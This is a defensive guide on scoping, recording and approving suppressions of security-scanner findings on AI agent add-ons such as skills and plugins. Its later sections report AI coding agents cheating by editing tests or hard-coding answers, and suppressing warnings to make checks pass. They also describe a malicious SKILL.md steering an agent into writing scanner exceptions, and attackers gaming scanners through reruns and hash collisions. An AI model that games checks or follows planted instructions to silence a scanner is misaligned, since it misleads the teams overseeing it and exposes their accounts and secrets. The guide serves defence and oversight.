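### Why the 4% is not a forecast for add-ons

Hu and colleagues studied 46 projects whose authors meant no harm. Only 39 (0.5%) of the 7,357 suppressions in those projects concerned security, while 35.5% concerned conventions such as naming and 18.4% concerned code that catches errors too broadly. Some differences between those projects and a collection of add-ons make an exception more likely to come to hide something, and others make it less likely.

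Almost any new code can break a rule about naming or error handling, so a broad suppression of such a rule soon hides a new finding. A rule about credentials applies only where a skill handles a secret, so broad suppressions should hide new findings less often in add-ons. But this difference mostly disappears with a scanner like SkillSpector, which reports something on nearly every ClawHub skill.

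Add-ons also change less often than the Python projects, which lowers the rate further. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found that most software-engineering skills on ClawHub had received no update since their first release. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of the skills people copied into their own repositories received no updates afterwards. Huang and colleagues included only skills with more than three commits, yet 58.5% of the 84,200 GitHub skills they studied had changed fewer than five times.

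The skills that do change are often the riskier ones. Among those with more than 20 changes, 86.9% were packages with extra documents, scripts or project files, which give a scanner more to flag and a reviewer more to accept. In Huang and colleagues' data, 83.1% of successive changes to a skill were less than a week apart, and the Paperclip copies turned malicious six days after their first listing. An exception for an add-on may therefore go wrong much sooner than the average of 230.8 days in the Python projects.

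Broader exceptions hide new problems more often. If whole-file comments account for so many of the cases in ordinary code, then publisher allowlists and rules switched off for a whole folder, both common ways of accepting findings on add-ons, should hide even more.

Hostile authors also make it more likely that an old exception will hide a new problem, because they can shape an update to fit the exception. Sigma's exclusions are public, so an attacker can read them and choose a file name that matches one. A team's own configuration is usually private, so the attacker has to guess. Some guesses are easy, since a skill that legitimately uses an API key will set off a credential rule in many scanners, and many reviewers will have dismissed that finding.

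A bad exception may also stay in place for a long time. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 changes that added exclusions to Sigma's rules and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. They argue that maintainers usually revisit a rule because it has raised an alarm, and an exclusion stops that alarm. This suggests that people won't notice a bad exception just by running the scanner. But the study measured how long exclusions lasted, not how many of them hid a real attack.

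For most teams that number will be far below 4%, because most add-ons are harmless whether or not they change. Suppose a team has exceptions for 40 skills. At Hu and colleagues' rate, one or two of the exceptions would hide a new finding, most likely a false alarm. At the 0.16% base rate, only about one such team in 16 would have a malicious skill among the 40. If the skills came from ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, when 12% of its skills were malicious, the team would have about five malicious skills before any review.

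## Write an exception that covers one finding

An exception needs a match key that covers the accepted finding and as little else as possible. In the weather example, a match key made of a rule and a folder was too broad. If it had also included the flagged line, the exception would have hidden the finding about the forecast key, and the scanner would still have reported the theft of the email key. But reviewers can use only the properties that their scanner offers, and these vary widely between scanners.

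### What scanners match on

Cisco's code editor extension, which checks MCP servers and skills, can suppress findings based on a name alone. According to Cisco's *Settings Reference*, the extension keeps lists of trusted servers, tools and skills and suppresses the findings for anything on them. Users can add an item from the scan results with an "Add to Allowlist" action, so the broadest exception is also among the easiest to write. Someone who uses that action to dismiss one finding also hides anything the scanner later reports about that item, under any rule.

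An exception can also match on a value. Cisco's *Advanced Features* describes policy files that list known test credentials, folders that a script may delete, and domains from which a script may download an installer. Each entry applies to every skill in which the value appears. This works well for published test credentials, which are useless to a thief, but less well for installer domains, which can later deliver a different program. The sample policy also lowers the severity of findings about shell commands in documentation, and the malicious command in the copied Paperclip skills was in an installation guide.

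Another Cisco product, DefenseClaw, uses a language model to look for personal data and injected instructions. Cisco's *Suppressions* gives a sample exception for false alarms about phone numbers. The exception hides the finding only if the flagged value has ten digits and is a plausible Unix timestamp, the number of seconds since 1970. Current timestamps begin with 1 and North American area codes never do, so real North American phone numbers still appear.

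One command in NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* creates a baseline from all of a skill's current findings. An entry in the baseline can be a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a finding's properties, or a pattern for the rule, the file path or the message. A tutorial reposted by gmagazine includes a pattern entry that hides findings about dependencies without a fixed version in any file named requirements.txt, because a ticket already tracks the problem. The entry also hides the same problem in any dependency that somebody adds to such a file later.

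NVIDIA's overview doesn't define what goes into a fingerprint. The tutorial's code passes the contents of the skill's files to the function that builds the baseline, which suggests that the fingerprint depends on the flagged text. A team can test this scanner or any other by accepting one finding in a copy of a skill, then changing one thing at a time, such as the flagged line, the line above it or the file's name, and rescanning after each change. If a change brings the finding back, it affects the fingerprint.

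AgentShield, another scanner for agent add-ons, distinguishes ignoring a rule, which hides all its findings, from suppressing one fingerprint, which requires a written reason (*Suppressions*).

Some tools include the version in the key. bomdrift compares lists of a program's dependencies and reports risky changes. According to bomdrift's *Baseline & suppression*, its stored findings match on package, version and security advisory number, so a finding comes back with the next version of the package. But reviewers can also accept an advisory by typing a short command in a comment on a code change. As with Cisco's button, this quicker method creates a broader exception, which covers the advisory in every package.

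### How a baseline changes SkillSpector's score

SkillSpector leaves suppressed findings out of the risk score. It counts 50 points for a Critical finding, 25 for a High one, 10 for a Medium one and 5 for a Low one, and multiplies the sum by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts. It advises against installing a skill that scores above 50.

Suppose a skill with scripts has one High and one Medium finding, both harmless. Its score is 35 × 1.3 = 45.5, so SkillSpector advises caution. An update adds another High finding, which raises the score to 60 × 1.3 = 78, and SkillSpector advises against installing the skill. If the team had put the first two findings in a baseline, only the new one would count. The score would be 25 × 1.3 = 32.5, and SkillSpector would still advise only caution.

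The skill passes even though the exception is as narrow as it can be and the scanner reports the new finding. An automatic check may miss a "caution" result, because the scanner returns the same exit code for "safe" and "caution". A team that uses baselines should therefore have somebody review every new High or Critical finding, whatever the total score.

### Testing OpenClaw's example

An exception in OpenClaw's security audit must give the exact identifier of a check. It can also give text that the finding's title or detail must contain, regardless of case.

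An exception that gives only an identifier can hide many findings. In OpenClaw's list of checks, `plugins.code_safety` covers any suspicious or dangerous pattern that the scan finds in a plugin's code. The separate findings for dangerous settings also share an identifier, so an exception for just one of them needs to include the setting's name. Under the documented rule, an exception without the name would hide them all, including any for settings that somebody switches on later.

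The sample exception in OpenClaw's documentation accepts a warning that an agent may be able to use plugin tools under a permissive policy. It applies if the finding's detail contains "Enabled extension plugins: gbrain". In an April 2026 copy of the source code, a single finding lists all enabled plugins, separated by commas and followed by a full stop. The table shows what would happen with some invented plugins.

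| Enabled plugins | How the detail begins | Does the exception match? |
|---|---|---|
| gbrain | Enabled extension plugins: gbrain. | Yes |
| gbrain and mailer | Enabled extension plugins: gbrain, mailer. | Yes |
| calendar and gbrain | Enabled extension plugins: calendar, gbrain. | No |
| gbrain-sync | Enabled extension plugins: gbrain-sync. | Yes |

A second plugin therefore brings the finding back only if it comes before gbrain in the list. The order depends on how the computer lists the plugins' folder, not on risk. This is inferred from the documented matching rule and the code that writes the finding's text, not from running the audit, and a later version may word the finding differently.

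Adding the full stop to the exception ("Enabled extension plugins: gbrain.") would make it match only the first row. But after the plugins, the finding also lists the agents that have a permissive policy. If the team later gives such a policy to an agent that reads messages from strangers, the audit adds that agent to the list, and the exception still hides the finding. Adding more text to the exception can't prevent this, because the list of agents runs to the end of the detail and a text match can't require that nothing follows. The team would do better to restrict the plugin's tools, which removes the finding.

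The same source code has a function that joins several code scan hits into one text, with one line per hit. If a finding contains this text, an exception that matches one line hides the whole finding, including hits added later.

### How four keys respond to later changes

The next table shows how the exception for the weather skill works under four possible keys. "File" means the path including the skill's folder. The package hash is a code computed from all the skill's files, so it changes if any of them changes.

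| Later event | Rule alone | Rule and add-on name | Rule, file and flagged text | The same plus a package hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new line in the skill steals the email key | Hides the theft | Hides the theft | Shows it | Shows it |
| A different skill steals a key | Hides the theft | Shows it | Shows it | Shows it |
| An update only adds a temperature unit | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Reopens needlessly |
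| The author renames the script | Stays quiet | Stays quiet | Reopens needlessly | Reopens needlessly |
| The vendor extends the rule to new kinds of theft | Hides the new findings in all add-ons | Hides the new findings in this skill | Hides only new objections to the accepted line | Hides only new objections to the accepted line |
| The vendor renames the rule | Reopens needlessly | Reopens needlessly | Reopens needlessly | Reopens needlessly |

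The key with the rule, file and flagged text gives the best balance because it hides neither theft and reopens the finding needlessly only after a rename, which is rare and quick to check. Adding the rule's version to the key would also catch cases where an updated rule flags the accepted line for a new reason, but every scanner update that changed the rule would reopen all of its exceptions. A team can instead read the vendor's release notes and review the exceptions for the rules that changed.

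A scanner may match a field more loosely than the field's name suggests. sqc, a checker for C code, matches on a file, a rule and a hash, but its file field accepts any path with the given ending, so an entry for `ringbuffer.c` also covers a file of that name in another folder. The hash limits these extra matches, but sqc also allows wildcard entries without a hash.

If a scanner can't match on the flagged text, a limit on the number of hidden findings helps. Salesforce's *Suppress Violations* describes an analyser in which a team that accepts violations in a file or folder states the maximum number to suppress. If the weather skill's exception allowed one credential finding, the scanner could hide only one of the two present after the update. The one it shows may be the harmless one, so the reviewer has to look at both. The limit doesn't help if the update replaces the harmless line with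 the malicious one, because there is still only one finding.

A language model may describe the same problem in different words on each run, so an exception whose key includes the message may stop matching even though the file hasn't changed. The reviewer may then switch to a looser pattern, such as any message that mentions credentials, which would also cover the theft. The key should use the text of the add-on, not the model's description of it.

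### The price of the strictest key

If every exception's key includes a package hash, each update to an add-on reopens its exception. A team with exceptions for 40 add-ons that each publish two updates a month would have 80 reviews a month, or nearly 27 hours of work at 20 minutes each. Many teams will have add-ons that update less often, since most software-engineering skills on ClawHub had never received an update. With one update per add-on every three months, the team would have about 13 reviews a month, which would take between four and five hours.

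Nearly all of the 80 reviews would end in approval, and a reviewer who gets as used to them as Anthropic's testers did to permission prompts will soon approve updates without reading them. The strict key would then protect the team little better than a loose one, even though the team's records would list every version as checked.

If an exception's key includes the flagged text, reviewers have much less work. If one update in ten changes a flagged passage, 8 of the 80 updates reopen an exception, and each time the reviewer has something specific to check.

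The team can also keep the strictest key for the exceptions that could do the most harm, such as those for valuable secrets or downloaded programs. If 10 of the 40 add-ons have such exceptions, their 20 monthly updates all need a review. The other 30 add-ons have 60 updates, of which 6 reopen an exception, so the total is 26 reviews a month, or just under nine hours.

Storing a hash for each file shortens reviews because the reviewer can see which files changed and read only those. A single hash for the whole package shows only that something changed. cc-audit stores a hash for each file to detect a "rug pull", in which an author makes a harmless add-on malicious after people have accepted it.

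### Hashing only the flagged passage

A scanner can store a hash of the flagged passage in its configuration instead of the text itself, compute the hash again at the next scan, and hide the finding if the two match. The exception then still applies after edits elsewhere in the file, but the finding returns if somebody edits the passage.

But a passage can stay the same while its effect changes. Suppose that line 4 of the weather script sets an address and line 31 uses it:

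```python
URL = "https://api.forecast.example/v1"        # line 4
requests.get(URL, headers={"X-Key": key})      # line 31
```

The scanner flags line 31, and the reviewer accepts the finding because the key goes to the forecast service. An update then changes the address on line 4 to an attacker's. Line 31 has not changed, so its hash still matches and the scanner hides the finding.

The reviewer based the judgement on which key the script reads, where it sends the key, and the line that sends it, so the hash should cover every line that determines these. If the scanner can't do this, the next best choice is a hash of the whole script, which reopens the exception more often than a hash of one line but less often than a hash of the package.

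An exception's hash should cover more text for English instructions than for code. A sentence in SKILL.md such as "send the report to the address below" depends on another sentence, and a later paragraph can change the meaning of everything before it. An exception for a finding in SKILL.md should therefore include a hash of the whole file.

An accepted finding can depend on content outside the file it was found in. taudit, which checks the automated pipelines that build and release software, stores a hash of the templates, repositories and other components on which a pipeline depends. If these change, it can stop applying the exceptions even if the pipeline's own file hasn't changed. An equivalent for add-ons would cover the agent's standing instructions and the list of secrets in its environment. A hash of local files doesn't cover online content that a skill fetches when it runs.

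If the scanner includes line positions in the text it hashes, nearby edits can break the match, as in a tool from Intel that identifies a problem by its position within a function. Ignoring spaces keeps reformatting from reopening exceptions, but the scanner can then miss a real change in Python, where indentation decides which commands run under a condition.

A scanner that checks strangers' add-ons should also use a full-length hash, because a hostile author can exploit a shortened one. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. taudit shortens its fingerprints to 16, which is enough to tell honest findings apart. But an author who writes both the harmless passage and its malicious replacement can try many variants of each, perhaps by altering a comment, until a harmless version and a malicious one have the same short hash. This takes about 2³² (four billion) attempts, which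 an ordinary computer can make in an hour. Finding a match on all 64 digits would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

### What to record

People also need to know why an exception exists, so that they can review it later without repeating the whole investigation. A complete record for the weather skill might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Credential access, High, in `scripts/fetch.py` |
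| Match key | Rule, file, and a hash of the lines that read the key, set the address and send the request |
| Add-on version | 1.4.0, with a hash for each file |
| Reason | The script needs the forecast key and sends it only to the service that issued it |
| Evidence | Both reviewers read the script; in an isolated container with a fake key, it contacted only `api.forecast.example` |
| Author | The name of the person who granted the exception, and the date, 1 December 2026 |
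| Scanner | The versions of the scanner and its rules, and the language model, if it uses one |
| Limit | One finding |
| End date | 1 March 2027 |

An exception's reason is a claim, and its evidence is what someone did to check it. With both, a later reviewer can repeat the check on a new version and see whether the claim still holds, rather than relying on a colleague's opinion.

Tools can require a reason but can't ensure that it is a good one. taudit rejects reasons shorter than ten characters to exclude entries such as "todo". "False positive" has 14 characters and would pass, though AgentShield's guidance advises against it because it doesn't explain anything. A baseline command can also attach one reason to many findings. The code in the tutorial for SkillSpector gives every finding in a skill the reason "Accepted during onboarding review", from which a later reader learns nothing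 about any of them.

taudit treats such bulk entries more cautiously. When it stores a pipeline's existing findings in a baseline, it gives them no reason, and a Critical finding without one still makes the check fail. To accept a Critical finding, someone has to acknowledge its severity, write a reason and set an end date no more than 90 days away. A team can apply the same rule to add-ons even if its scanner doesn't enforce it: one command may accept the Low findings, but each Critical one needs its own record.

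The record should also keep the severity the finding had when somebody accepted it. If the scanner later raises the finding from Medium to Critical, somebody needs to judge it again, even if the file hasn't changed.

bomdrift adds a status to the record. The status can be "not affected", "affected", "fixed" or "under investigation", and the last is the default, so that an entry doesn't claim more than anyone has established. For add-ons, a status would separate harmless findings from postponed repairs, which developers often hide in the same way.

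An exception can record the add-on's version without including it in the match key. Including it in the key would reopen the exception after every update. The recorded version has no effect until someone reviews the exception, when the reviewer can use it to compare the accepted files with the current ones and read only the differences. This review happens on the end date unless something else reopens the exception earlier.

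### Keep counting hidden findings

A scanner should report how many findings it hid, because a report without that number looks the same whether the add-on is clean or an exception covers everything. The number can also show that an exception has started to cover more than the reviewer intended. In the file of Python tests that Hu and colleagues examined, one comment went from hiding 3 warnings to hiding 59. The developer might have noticed if the tool had shown the count.

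OpenClaw removes accepted findings from the main list but keeps them under `suppressedFindings` in its JSON output. If the team has configured any exceptions, the audit also shows a notice that nobody can suppress. But the notice has the lowest severity, Info, and one of the documentation's sample commands prints only Critical findings. A team that runs that command every night would never see the notice.

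Other tools differ in what they show. One SaferSkills test checks whether an agent leaks planted secrets. It still counts leaks that a team has accepted, but they can't make the check fail. SecureScan labels each hidden finding with what hid it, which can be a comment in the file, the configuration or a baseline. It shows these findings in the terminal but leaves them out of most exported reports unless the user asks for them. In NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator, a model can review the scanner's findings, and those it confidently judges false stay in the report at Info level with an explanation. This is safer than dropping a finding without a trace, as AI-Infra-Guard sometimes does, because a person can still notice the model's mistake.

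If one hidden finding disappears and another takes its place, the total number of hidden findings stays the same. To catch such swaps, the scanner has to store the fingerprints of hidden findings and compare them with those from the previous scan. Cisco's editor extension offers a similar comparison for ordinary results, sorting them into new, resolved and unchanged findings. This would be just as useful for hidden ones.

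### Suppressions and fingerprints in SARIF

Teams often send results from several scanners to one dashboard, and exceptions have to carry over with them. Many scanners, including SkillSpector and AgentShield, can export results in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a JSON standard for findings published by the standards organisation OASIS. In SARIF, a finding is a "result" with a rule, a message and a location, and it can also include fingerprints and suppressions.

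SARIF has two fields for recognising the same finding in different scans. Each code in `fingerprints` identifies the finding by itself. The codes in `partialFingerprints`, such as a hash of the flagged line, help to identify it, and the receiving system can combine them with other information. Each code has a name, which can include a version number so that systems don't compare codes computed in different ways. The standard doesn't prescribe how to compute the codes, so two scanners can export valid SARIF and still produce different results on whether an edited line contains the same finding.

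A result can also include a list of suppressions. Each one has a kind, either `inSource` for a comment in the file or `external` for an entry kept elsewhere, such as in a configuration file or a database. It can have a written justification and a status of `accepted`, `underReview` or `rejected`. The result counts as suppressed if it has at least one suppression and none is under review or rejected. A team can therefore export a proposed exception as `underReview` without hiding the finding before somebody approves it.

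SARIF 2.1.0, the version that SkillSpector exports, has no standard field for a suppression's end date, its evidence or the person who approved it. A scanner can put these in SARIF's field for extra properties, but the receiving system may ignore them. taudit, for example, adds the original severity and the reason to its exported findings as custom fields. It also uses the same fingerprint in SARIF as in its baseline, so that people can trace a finding on the dashboard to the right exception. An automated test checks that the fingerprints match.

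If a scanner leaves hidden findings out of its SARIF file, as SecureScan does by default, the suppression field serves no purpose. An accepted finding looks the same on the dashboard as a repaired one, and if the exception ends, the finding appears to be new. If the scanner exports the suppression but the dashboard ignores it, people have to dismiss the finding again. A team can check for both problems by accepting one harmless finding and seeing whether it reaches the dashboard marked as suppressed, with its reason.

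## Decide who may grant an exception

Even a narrow, well-documented exception is worthless if the wrong person grants it, because an attacker can write a convincing reason for hiding a finding in their own skill. Five parties can hide a finding on an add-on, and they differ in what they know and why they want a clean report.

| Party | What it knows | What it gains from a clean report | What its exception may affect |
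|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The code and the reasons for it | More installs or, for an attacker, more victims | Nothing in the installer's scan |
| Hub | The publisher's history and users' reports | More listings and fewer complaints from publishers | Its own listings and labels |
| Organisation | Its own secrets and accounts | Less review work, but it bears most of the loss | Scans of its own machines |
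| User | The task the add-on is for | A working add-on right away | Minor findings that could hurt only that user |
| Agent | The text of every file, including any lies in it | A finished task | Nothing until a person approves |

### Comments inside the package

The publisher can often explain a finding faster than anyone else. ClawHub's audit considers context from publishers, and OpenClaw forbids publishers from manipulating the hub's trust signals or moderation systems. A reviewer can check a publisher's explanation against the code, but a suppression comment inside the package removes the finding before anyone can check it.

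Trusting only reputable publishers doesn't solve this. Red Hat (2026) warns plugin maintainers that an attacker who compromises any point in their release pipeline also compromises every machine that installs or updates the plugin. The attacker could add suppression comments to the same release.

Scanners treat such comments very differently. If a line in a skill carries the comment `aguara-ignore` with a rule's identifier, Aguara, a scanner for skills and MCP servers, leaves the finding out of its output in every format and out of its counts, and the finding doesn't affect the exit code. One example in Aguara's guide hides a finding about a command that downloads a script and runs it immediately, which is how many attacks begin. The comments don't affect Aguara's check for files that have changed since an earlier scan.

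According to Palo Alto Networks' *Developer suppressions*, its code scanner still creates the finding, marks it as suppressed, and lets a team write policies that depend on the mark. A team could use this to send every High finding that a publisher has suppressed to a reviewer. Similar tools that use language models to look for vulnerabilities in code also differ in how they handle suppressions. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) found that some silently honour authors' suppression comments, while others switch them off or treat the repository's text as data.

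A team can check whether suppression comments hide findings in its scanner by adding one to a copy of a known malicious skill and scanning it again. If the finding disappears, the team should disable suppression comments in the scanner or, if it has no such option, delete them from a copy of each add-on before scanning it. Comparing scans of the original and the cleaned copy shows which findings the publisher suppressed, and the reviewer should read those first. The scanner should also load its configuration and baseline from outside the add-on's folder.

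### How hubs handle disputes

A publisher whose harmless skill is blocked needs a way to get the verdict corrected. In May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, ClawHub let owners request a rescan, and they might also be able to appeal by explaining what had changed or why the flag was wrong. By July, OpenClaw's *CLI* described a command that let owners rerun the scan themselves and store the new result with the published version. They could also download the full report on a blocked version.

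By November, OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* told owners of a version that the scanner had marked as malicious to read the report, fix the listing and upload it under a new version number. The appeal form was for people locked out by a ban or a disabled account. ClawHub can still lift a hold when it confirms a false positive, and its staff have commands for rescanning a skill, revoking a version and lifting a hold on a publisher.

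Both remedies can also help an attacker. Verdicts from model-based scanners vary between runs, so an owner who can rerun the scan may get a clean result by repeating it. If a scanner clears a malicious skill in one run out of five, five reruns have a 67% chance of producing at least one clean verdict. A hub can prevent this by keeping the worst result until a person has looked at it. The second remedy lets an attacker use the report to learn what to disguise, and it forces the owner of a harmless skill, who has nothing to fix, to reword it until it passes.

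On the plugin hub for QGIS, a mapping program, publishers can skip some scanning rules but not the mandatory ones. According to QGIS's *Security Scanning*, a publisher who thinks a mandatory rule is wrong can ask the site's administrators to review it. The administrators may change the rule's configuration or let publishers skip it, but the request alone doesn't unblock the plugin.

If ClawHub lifts a hold, the skill becomes available again. The installer should still judge its own scanner's findings, because even a careful hub doesn't know which accounts the installer's agent can use.

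### Who gets scanning from Anthropic

Anthropic scans skills and plugins only for customers on its Enterprise plan. According to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, the scan runs when somebody uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, and returns pass, warn or fail. Scanning is on by default for Enterprise organisations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October 2026.

Even on that plan, Anthropic doesn't scan MCP servers, skills shared through them, skills that people create with Claude, or anything the organisation already had when it turned scanning on. It does no scanning for organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain no data, or use the settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, skills uploaded through the API aren't scanned either.

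Companies on the cheaper Team plan get no scanning. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) notes that the Team plan starts at 2 seats and Enterprise at 20, so a company of ten would have to buy ten more seats than it needs to get scanning. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, publishing on Team plans is normally set to "Open" at the start, so a skill submitted by any member goes into the organisation's library without a scan or review.

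An owner at a company on the Team plan can set publishing to "Requires review", although Novaknown argues that the only control such a company can enforce is to turn off skill creation. An owner must then approve every submission and every later version, and can see all the files and what has changed since the published version. The review doesn't cover skills that members upload for themselves or share directly with colleagues.

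Anthropic lets users dismiss a warning, but only owners and people whose role lets them manage the organisation's libraries can choose "Allow anyway" for a blocked add-on. They can revoke this permission, which covers only one version, and Anthropic scans the next version afresh. Allowing an add-on also removes the banner for everyone with access, so one person decides for all of them. Anthropic is rolling out the button gradually, which may be why its provisioning page still states that nobody can approve a blocked skill for the organisation.

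Owners and other reviewers don't need approval for their own submissions, which is the weak point. On a Team plan, an owner's skill therefore reaches the library without a scan or a second reader, even if the organisation requires review for everyone else. Anthropic's guide for businesses, which Novaknown quotes, advises that skill authors "should not be their own reviewers". To follow that advice, owners have to arrange reviews among themselves.

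### Exceptions inside the organisation

An organisation's exceptions should take effect in its own scans, because it knows what its agents can reach and would bear most of the loss. It still has to decide who on its staff may write them. Cisco's *Scanner policies* includes a sample policy in which DefenseClaw warns about Medium findings and blocks High and Critical ones. A trust table then lets through anything signed by the engineering group if its findings are no higher than Medium, and anything signed by the security group if its findings are no higher than High, so neither group can pass a Critical finding.

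The table rightly gives more authority to the people with more expertise, but it approves signers instead of findings. Once the security group has signed a skill, nobody has to read its High findings. The engineering group may also be signing skills that it wrote itself. A reviewer can use a signature as good evidence of where an add-on came from.

Speakeasy, which sells controls for AI agents, reserves exceptions for administrators. According to Speakeasy's *Exclusion Rules*, ordinary members can't view the list. Saving an exclusion hides matching findings that already exist, and deleting it brings them back. A mistaken exclusion can therefore hide evidence of an earlier theft. Hiding the list protects the excluded values, which are often sensitive, but a member who knows that a "test account" is now in real use can't spot the error. It would be better to let only a few people write exclusions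 but let everyone read the reasons for them.

Individual users know best whether they need an add-on, but they are in a hurry and approve nearly everything, as they do with permission prompts. They should be able to dismiss a finding only if it could harm no one else.

### When the agent writes the exception

A scanner finding may block an agent from installing or updating an add-on, and the agent may be able to edit the scanner's configuration. Because the agent also reads the add-on, a malicious SKILL.md can present adding an exception as an ordinary setup step. If the agent follows that step, the add-on's publisher has in effect granted the exception.

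The July 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Security* required an agent to get approval before adding or removing suppressions through shell commands, because suppressions "can hide standing risk". The only exemption was for trusted local automation that already ran commands with full access and without prompts. By October, OpenClaw had replaced this rule with a statement that commands that change suppressions follow the ordinary approval policy, and that inspecting a command's text doesn't protect the configuration from changes.

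The new rule is weaker, but it describes the protection more accurately. OpenClaw could enforce the old rule only by recognising from a command's text that the command would change a suppression. But a command can run a script with an innocent name, or copy a prepared file over the configuration, without mentioning suppressions. Under the new rule, a team that lets its agent run any Python program without asking has also let it write exceptions.

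The team should therefore keep its exceptions where the agent's account can't write, such as under a different user account or in a repository where a person has to approve each change. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents with written rules and with a gate, a program that refuses forbidden requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, and it refused one agent's attempt seven times. With a neutral rules file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in only 4 of 60 runs, but the team needs protection in those few cases.

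No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to count how often coding agents add comments that disable a linter (a tool that checks code for errors and bad style) to make a check pass. The nearest evidence is *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by editing the tests or hard-coding the answers. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated outright in some cases. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran linters on code before and after commits written by AI tools, and researchers could use the same method to count new suppression comments. Linters normally obey these comments, so unless researchers set the linters to ignore them, a commit that hides a problem looks like one that fixes it.

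Some systems let agents suppress warnings by design. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that classifies each warning and suppresses those it considers false. It can do this with the comment `//NOSONAR`, which hides every warning on the line. In *AgenticTyper* (2026), agents add type information to old JavaScript programs and suppress an error when they can't resolve it without changing what the program does. They mark real bugs for a person to review and give a neutral explanation for the rest, so a postponed repair doesn't look like a false alarm.

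Agents also make the opposite mistake. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), models removed a network setting in 79 of 83 cases because an analyser had flagged it, although the program needed the setting and the prompt told them to put the task first. An agent told to clear the finding on the weather skill might delete the line that reads the forecast key, which would break the skill.

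An agent can collect the evidence, fill in the record and submit the exception as `underReview`, and a person then decides. ClawHub's moderators use an agent in a similar way. The agent's instructions require a named target and a reason, and it must show the exact command and ask for confirmation unless the moderator has already told it to proceed.

### Severity, reach and delay

Separation of duties means that the person who wants an add-on isn't the one who approves its exceptions. It catches more mistakes but takes time. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied agent-proposed changes that altered both an application's code and the systems it runs on. The changes that people explicitly reviewed waited about 16 to 50 hours, while 43% to 56% of all the changes were merged without any human inspection. If each of the 13 blocks a month in the earlier forecast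 waited that long for a second person, the team's add-ons would spend a total of about 200 to 650 hours a month on hold. If only three needed a second person, the total would be about 50 to 150 hours.

A second approver also adds limited protection. Two people who each stop dangerous add-ons 17% of the time, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, would together stop 31% if they judged independently. The second person will probably look less closely after seeing a colleague's approval, so they should write down their own judgement before reading the first.

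The team can require a second approval only for the worst cases, judged by the finding's severity and its reach, meaning what the add-on could damage if the approval is wrong. The scanner reports the severity, but the team has to work out the reach because it depends on which accounts and secrets the agent can access.

| Severity | One user's files, or a key that the team can cancel quickly | The team's shared accounts | Customers, payments or other teams' systems |
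|---|---|---|---|
| Low or Medium | The user | A reviewer | A reviewer and the system's owner |
| High | A reviewer | A reviewer and the system's owner | The security lead and the system's owner |
| Critical | A reviewer and the system's owner | The security lead and the system's owner | Nobody |

A reviewer here is someone who neither wrote the add-on nor asked for it. The system's owner is whoever would have to deal with the damage. Where the table lists "Nobody" as the approver, the team has to fix the add-on or do without it. Each approver needs a deputy, and the add-on stays blocked until one of them answers.

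One reviewer can approve the exception for the weather skill's finding because, although it is rated High, it puts only an easily cancelled key at risk. An exception for the later line that steals the email key would need approval from two people, because that line would put the team's shared accounts at risk.

Suppose a skill handles customers' support tickets, and the scanner reports a Medium finding because the instructions tell the agent to go on to phase 3 without asking. The agent can write to customers and open their records, so the table requires a reviewer and the owner of the support system to decide, even though the user could dismiss the finding on severity alone. If phase 3 only drafts replies, they can grant the exception. If phase 3 sends the replies, they should have the instruction removed.

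The video skill's remote-code finding is rated High, and some of the agent's accounts hold customers' records, so the security lead and the owner of those records decide whether to grant an exception. They should keep the skill on hold. Someone who needs a video converted today can run the skill on an isolated machine with no accounts or secrets. The skill can then reach only one user's files, so a single reviewer can approve an exception for that machine.

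## Remove exceptions that are out of date and test those that remain

Teams have a reason for each exception they accept, but over time some exceptions stop hiding anything, and others start to hide findings that their reviewers never saw. A scanner can detect the unused ones by itself, but a team needs an end date, a change in the add-on, or a deliberate test to find the others.

### How tools find unused exceptions

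To detect an unused exception, a tool works out what it would report if the exception were removed. OpenJDK's *Add lint warnings for unnecessary warning suppression*, a proposal for the Java compiler, defines a suppression as unnecessary if removing it, with its category of warning switched on, would produce no new warning of that category in the code it covers. The category must be switched on because otherwise all its suppressions would look unnecessary. If two nested suppressions cover the same warning, the compiler treats the inner one as necessary and reports the outer one as unnecessary. An analysis of the JDK, Java's development kit, found more than 400 unnecessary suppressions.

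Teams that scan add-ons should likewise look for unused exceptions only in a full scan, with every check switched on. If a team runs its nightly scan without the language model to save money, every exception for a finding that only the model makes will look unused.

One clean-up isn't enough. Cobbs (2025), in *RFR*, his request for reviews of the Java change, recalls first submitting a dozen changes that removed unnecessary suppressions. The project accepted them, but people kept adding new ones too fast for him to keep up. He concluded that the clean-up would last only if the build failed whenever someone added another. According to OpenJDK's mailing list, developers were still discussing the change in April 2026.

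PVS-Studio, a commercial code analyser, has released a tool that deletes redundant suppression comments. PVS-Studio's *Comments that outlived errors* (2026) reports that 324 of the 744 comments in the company's own code (44%) were redundant, as were 270 of 2,215 (12%) in Unreal Engine, a large game engine. In the Python projects described earlier, the share was 50.8%. PVS-Studio attributes the high share in its own code to improvements in its analyser, but the counts don't separate comments made redundant by those improvements from comments made redundant by code changes.

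The analyser identifies redundant comments for the deletion tool, because a plain text search can't distinguish a suppression comment from the same characters inside a string. It records each comment's position and a checksum of the file, so that the deletion tool can skip a file that has changed since the analysis. If a program runs on several operating systems, the tool deletes a comment only if it is redundant on all of them. A team whose scanner uses a language model can similarly treat an exception as unused only if it hides nothing in three separate runs.

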